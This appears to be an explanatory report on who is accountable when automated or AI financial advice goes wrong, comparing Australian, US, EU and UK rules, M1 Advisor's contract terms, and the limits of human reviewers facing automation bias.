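The person who can prevent a repeat is whoever controls the summary that reviewers see, and that person may never have heard of Ruth. Dan is the easiest to blame because his name is on the approval, but if the firm replaces him, the next reviewer will see the same summary and probably approve the same advice. Blaming the supplier would be no more useful, since even a perfect model can't take account of a debt missing from its data.

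### Australia: the provider keeps the duties

Section 961(6) of Australia's Corporations Act places the duties that come with personal advice on whoever offers it through a computer program, usually a company. ASIC explains in RG 255 that hiring someone else to build the program doesn't transfer those duties. In its example, a licensed firm pays "Company A" to build an advice platform, including the algorithm. The firm still gives the advice, so it has to monitor the algorithm and meet the best interests duty. Company A doesn't need a licence because it isn't advising anyone.

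This helps Ruth, who can claim against the firm she dealt with and doesn't have to work out which company's code failed. It can be costly for the firm. Suppose a supplier's faulty code caused the pension error, for which the firm owed clients $1.8 million, and the supplier's contract capped its liability at $200,000. The firm would have to cover the other $1.6 million itself or through its insurance. ASIC expects firms to choose suppliers carefully and monitor them, and firms also have a financial reason to do so, since they may have to pay for a supplier's mistakes.

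Australia's regulator, ASIC, also requires a licensed provider of digital advice to have at least one person, called a "responsible manager", who meets the training and competence standards for human advisers. Pension funds, which run some of the country's digital advice tools, must also register accountable executives under a separate law, the Financial Accountability Regime.

### The United States: duties depend on registration

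In the United States, a company's duties to its clients depend on how it is registered. According to M1's *What is an AI financial advisor?*, a registered investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, and a broker must follow Regulation Best Interest when making recommendations to retail customers. A company that only supplies software owes neither duty. Ruth's rights could therefore differ depending on which kind of company showed her the same sentence about a fund.

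Section 215 of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 voids any waiver of the law behind an adviser's fiduciary duty. FINRA holds that brokers' duties don't change with the technology they use, and its supervision rule leaves final responsibility for supervision with the firm.

No SEC rule deals specifically with AI advice. The SEC proposed one on "predictive data analytics" in 2023 but withdrew it in 2025, as Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination?* (2026) recounts. The best guide to what the SEC will look for is its examiners' list of priorities, published on 23 October 2026. Following an executive order, the list uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. WilmerHale's *SEC 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) reports that the examiners want to know whether firms that use generative AI still meet their existing "technology-neutral" obligations.

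For automated advice, examiners will check three things, which National Law Review quotes:

1. Whether the firm describes its service fairly and accurately.
2. Whether its operations and controls match what it told investors.
3. Whether its algorithms produce advice consistent with investors' profiles or stated strategies.

Ruth's recommendation could pass all three checks. Her profile contains no debt, so a half-and-half portfolio is consistent with it. A firm could also pass the first two by truthfully telling clients that nobody reads the advice they receive, even though its oversight is weak. To find cases like Ruth's, examiners would have to compare the profile with what the client said.

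SEC examiners do have wider grounds to object. Dechert's *SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) notes that they will also ask whether a firm's financial conflicts affect its advice, and whether recommendations take account of matters such as costs and how easily the client can sell. But the priorities guide inspections and don't add to the law. SEC staff said in the previous year's edition, *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026), that it had no legal force and created no new obligations. The agency also has more than 34,000 registrants to cover (SEC, 2026), so a small adviser may wait years for an inspection.

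### The EU: investment advice is not "high-risk"

EU investment law is much the same as Australia's on this point. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which fills in the details of MiFID II, an investment firm that advises through an automated or semi-automated system remains fully responsible for assessing suitability. A firm that outsources important functions also remains fully responsible for them.

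The AI Act's strictest rules for services apply to the "high-risk" uses listed in its Annex III, which don't include investment advice. The list does include credit scoring, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page notes, and also risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. If Ruth's service offered to refinance her card and used AI to score her creditworthiness, that part of the service would probably be high-risk, but the part that chose her funds would not.

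The high-risk rules don't yet apply even to credit scoring. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, which gives firms a reason to launch early. However, since 2 August 2026, firms have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, including an advice chatbot.

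Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems, but it is an interesting model because it names automation bias. It requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" that they may rely on it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this duty falls on the provider, while the organisation using the system must appoint competent overseers under Article 26. Yet many causes of automation bias, such as how work is arranged, are under that organisation's control. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, since proving that a reviewer was biased often requires knowing the right answer.

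Dan's case supports their criticism. A warning about automation bias would have made little difference to someone with 72 seconds and a summary that omitted the debt. His employer set both conditions, but the Act's awareness provision puts no duty on the employer.

### The UK: a senior manager's reasonable steps

British law goes furthest in making individuals answer for a firm's failures. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can act against a senior manager if the firm broke a requirement, the manager was responsible for that part of the business, and the manager didn't take the steps someone in the job could reasonably be expected to take. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so a firm can't easily claim afterwards that nobody was in charge. The FCA's conduct rules let senior managers delegate, but only to a suitable person whose work they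 oversee.

Much therefore depends on what counts as reasonable. If the head of advice at Ruth's provider were a senior manager who knew that reviewers had 72 seconds per file and did nothing, that would be hard to defend. Another head of advice might have planted faulty files, found that reviewers caught only 15 per cent of them, asked the board for more staff and been refused in writing. That manager would have a much better defence, and the FCA would have more questions for the people who refused.

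None of this compensates Ruth. A senior manager's duty is to the regulator, so Ruth would still have to claim her $1,440 from the firm. The duty helps clients by giving someone with influence a personal reason to prevent the loss.

### M1 Advisor: a fiduciary without advisers

M1 Advisor, an American AI service launched in October 2026, separates legal liability from the power to change advice more completely than most services. M1 Advisory Services, the M1 affiliate that runs it, reported in an SEC filing on 1 October that it had 14 employees, none of whom perform advisory functions. It also reported $1.48 billion in 11,400 accounts, according to Cohen.

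The July version of M1 Advisory's *Investment Advisory Agreement* (2026) allows those employees to help with technical problems, explain how the system works and collect feedback, but not to write or alter advice for a particular client. The firm's legal status probably reinforces this ban. M1 registered with the SEC under an exemption for internet advisers, which requires it to give advice only through an interactive website. If an employee phoned Ruth with a better recommendation, M1 would break its agreement and might put its registration at risk.

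People supervise the system instead. The chief compliance officer oversees the monitoring, staff read samples of the replies, and unusual patterns trigger a human review. M1 can suspend the advice if it finds material errors. It asks clients who receive an odd recommendation to contact it before acting, so that staff can review the conversation and "take corrective action if necessary". In Ruth's case, staff could find the missing debt and have an engineer repair the software, but her new recommendation would still have to come from the software. The agreement contains no sample size, error rate or deadline for answering her.

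M1 accepts legal responsibility for the advice. "We're the fiduciary, whichever model is underneath," its founder, Brian Barnes, told Cohen. The agreement supports that, but the duty covers only recommendations about investments held at M1, not general guidance about the client's wider finances. The duty would apply if M1 Advisor told Ruth to put $80,000 into funds, but telling her to pay off a card from another bank first would count as general guidance. M1 would still have to recommend funds in her best interest, so she could argue that it should have considered a debt she had mentioned.

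The most important exclusion may be advice on retirement savings. M1 treats any information its software gives a client about moving savings from an employer's pension plan into an M1 account as educational, and doesn't accept the fiduciary duty that American pension law attaches to such advice. Moving these savings is the largest financial decision many people will make, and it would bring new money onto M1's platform.

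Barnes also told Cohen that clients keep their rights under securities law and that M1 remains liable for gross negligence or material breach. This is accurate, but other terms make those rights harder to use by requiring clients to arbitrate their claims individually. Betterment's less frequent tax checks cost about 25,000 clients an average of $76 each. Hardly anyone would go to arbitration over $76, so a firm with terms like M1's could cause $1.9 million in losses and face almost no claims unless the SEC stepped in.

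Clients must also cover M1's losses from inaccurate or incomplete information they gave it, unless an arbitrator or court finds that M1's fraud, wilful misconduct, gross negligence or material violation of the Advisers Act was the main cause. If a service never asks about debt, it is unclear whether the gap is in Ruth's answers or in the service's questions.

The agreement is also ambiguous about suppliers. M1 keeps its fiduciary duty whatever technology it uses, but disclaims responsibility for "service degradation" caused by a supplier's decisions beyond M1's reasonable control, except where the law requires otherwise. If a supplier's update made the advice worse, M1 and its client could each cite a clause in their favour.

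### The case for M1's approach

Barnes argues that wealth managers set minimums, often of $1 million or more, because human time is expensive, and that AI removes the need for them. M1 Advisor has no minimum and charges no advisory fee until the end of 2027. M1 charges $3 a month for its platform but waives this for clients with at least $10,000. A rival AI service costs $15 a month, according to Roberts (2026) in *A startup called Astor plugs into your brokerage account and texts you*. This is what a year would cost three savers, with an adviser who charges 1 per cent for comparison.

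| Savings | M1 Advisor | Astor | Adviser at 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $36 | $180 | $50, but few would accept the client |
| $80,000 | $0 | $180 | $800 |
| $1,000,000 | $0 | $180 | $10,000 |

For many people, the realistic alternative to automated advice is no advice. When ASIC wrote RG 255 in 2016, only about 20 per cent of Australian adults sought personal advice. Others will ask a general chatbot, whose maker owes them no fiduciary duty. ASIC's 2012 study of retirement advice showed that human advisers also make serious mistakes. Because M1 Advisor can't trade or move money, a bad recommendation has no effect until the client acts on it.

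M1's service so far seems to reach people with moderate wealth more than those with very little, based on the company's own figures. The average account holds about $130,000, though many accounts may be small. Barnes describes the typical client as someone in their 30s or 40s with a good income and substantial savings. These people often fall below a wealth manager's minimum, which still supports the argument about access.

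### The case against it

Nobody at M1 routinely reads clients' files, and cost doesn't fully explain why. At $30 for a half-hour review, reading all 11,400 accounts once a year would cost $342,000, or about 0.02 per cent of the assets. It would take 5,700 hours, more than three full-time jobs. That is a lot of work for a firm with 14 employees, but much less than approving every reply before the client sees it. A yearly review wouldn't stop bad advice from going out, but it could find clients like Ruth before they had paid many years of interest.

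Barnes says M1 tests each new model before release, but this doesn't fill this gap, because a client may have an unusual problem that the test cases don't cover.

Conflicts of interest are another concern. Clients must hold an account with M1's brokerage affiliate, which earns money from their orders, uninvested cash and borrowing. M1 Advisory states that it receives none of that revenue, but both companies have the same parent. In its *Form CRS Customer Relationship Summary* (2026), a disclosure that American advisers must give to clients, M1 Advisory acknowledges an incentive to increase the assets in an account. Ruth's best move would take $9,000 out of her account. M1 says its fiduciary duty requires it to recommend this anyway, but because no adviser is on her case, only M1's tests and samples could show whether the software does so.

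M1's approach is easiest to defend for a client choosing among diversified funds, where mistakes are usually small and reversible. It is much weaker for pension transfers, large debts and job losses, where clients need someone who can ask follow-up questions and then change the advice. M1 could strengthen its case by publishing how many replies its staff read and how often they find a serious fault.

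### Blame without control

Some critics would say that adding a reviewer like Dan could make matters worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers.

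One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made mistakes, but years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over without reliable speed readings.

Dan's position is similar in one respect. His approval lets the firm tell clients that a person checked their advice, and it gives the firm someone to discipline when the advice is wrong. If he has no real chance of finding the error, he is there mainly to take the blame.

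One argument for naming a responsible manager is that people take more care when they have to answer for the result, and there is some evidence for this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer errors from over-relying on automation when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. A named manager also has a motive, which a committee may lack, to fight for a budget, delay a launch or ask an awkward question.

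But the people in that experiment had instruments that could show them the automation was wrong, so accountability helped by making them check. Dan's summary did not mention a credit card, so he could not have found one by reading it more carefully.

So naming a person helps when that person has control, and the firm can test whether a reviewer has it. It could give 20 other reviewers Dan's file, with the same summary and the same 72 seconds. If 18 of them spot the problem, it is fair to ask why Dan didn't. If only two do, the manager who designed the summary and set the workload is at fault and should answer for it.

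M1 does not make scapegoats of its reviewers, because no reviewer approves individual advice. The human closest to the advice is now the client, who makes every final decision, must report changes in her information within ten days, and is warned to check the software's advice. If something goes wrong, a firm with terms like these can point to many things she should have done.

### When a client's approval becomes the firm's defence

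Client feedback can make this worse. If Ruth complains, her provider could reply that she accepted the recommendation, gave the service five stars and confirmed her profile a few months later. Even if all three are true, none shows that the advice suited her.

The value of her acceptance as evidence depends on how often clients accept bad advice. Suppose 5 per cent of recommendations are unsuitable, and that clients accept 90 per cent of suitable recommendations and 85 per cent of unsuitable ones. Among accepted recommendations, the unsuitable share is

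(0.05 × 0.85) ÷ (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.047

Her click therefore lowers the chance that the advice was unsuitable only from 5 per cent to 4.7 per cent. It is good evidence that she authorised the trade, which matters if she later denies placing it, but almost no evidence that the advice was suitable.

A client's confirmation of a profile is better evidence, but only for the facts the profile lists. When Ruth confirms her age and salary, the firm can reasonably rely on both. If the profile has no line for debts, her confirmation can't show that she had none.

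Some contracts treat silence as approval. Under M1's agreement, clients who don't object to an account statement within ten business days accept it as accurate. This rule is more reasonable for a list of trades, which clients can check against their own records, than it would be for advice. A firm that applied it to recommendations would be relying on the clients least likely to notice a mistake.

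Telling clients to verify the advice is the other way to shift responsibility. M1 warns that its software may invent facts, and that clients should check any specific claim that matters to an investment decision before relying on it. A notice on the help page for M1 Advisor, which states that AI generated the page, tells users to verify all information and to consult a qualified professional before making any financial decision. Clients who followed the notice would need a human adviser, but Barnes told Cohen that M1 intends the service to be clients' main source of advice and doesn't expect most of them to use a human adviser as well.

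A service can fairly ask Ruth to confirm her own salary, or to look up a fund's fee if it links to the fund's official document. She can't check whether 5 per cent is a sensible expected return on shares, or whether half her savings is too much to put in them. She came to the service because she didn't know these things. A warning is useful if it names what to check and how, but a general instruction to verify everything mainly gives the firm something to cite later.

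A simple rule would prevent most of this misuse. The firm may use a client's answer as evidence of a fact she knows or a choice she made, but it must use its own analysis to show that the advice is suitable for her.

### What a responsible person needs

A person can fairly be held responsible for automated advice only if they have enough authority, time, information and records. A reviewer and the manager of the whole service need different amounts of each.

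| | Reviewer of a recommendation | Manager who answers for the service |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can stop the advice, question the client and send the case to a colleague | Can suspend the service, refuse a release, direct repairs and set reviewers' workload |
| Time | Enough to find most planted faults | Protected hours every week, and notice before a supplier changes the model |
| Information | The client's own words, debts and reserves, and the true error rate for similar cases | Faults found and missed, complaints, referral rates and the results of release tests |
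| Records | What the reviewer saw, decided and why | Software versions, test results, known faults and any request the board refused |

Reviewers' time is the easiest part of oversight to check. Suppose the service makes 200 recommendations a day and a careful review takes half an hour. Reading them all would take 100 hours, but two reviewers who each spend six and a half hours a day on files can read only 26, or 13 per cent. The firm can hire more reviewers, advise fewer clients or tell clients that an adviser reads about one recommendation in eight.

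The responsible manager's authority has to extend to the model's supplier. A manager can't refuse a new model if the supplier replaces the old one overnight, so the contract should provide for advance notice, a period in which the old version stays available, and help with investigations. If the supplier won't agree, the firm should add its own checks around the model or choose another supplier.

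National Law Review warns that documents produced for an SEC examination may later become evidence in a lawsuit, and advises firms to keep legal analysis separate from business documents. This ordinary advice could tempt a firm to write down as little as possible about its mistakes. Whatever its lawyers think, the firm should record the facts of each fault, including who knew about it and when. It needs those records to find the other clients affected, and they protect a manager who raised the problem and was overruled.

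Before accepting the job, the manager could ask for a drill on an ordinary working day, in which someone reports that a fictional client's debt is missing from a summary. The manager would then have to find the chat, identify the software version, stop similar advice and get an engineer to start on a repair, without asking anyone for a favour. If that takes three days, the firm should fix the obstacles before it makes the manager responsible for the service.
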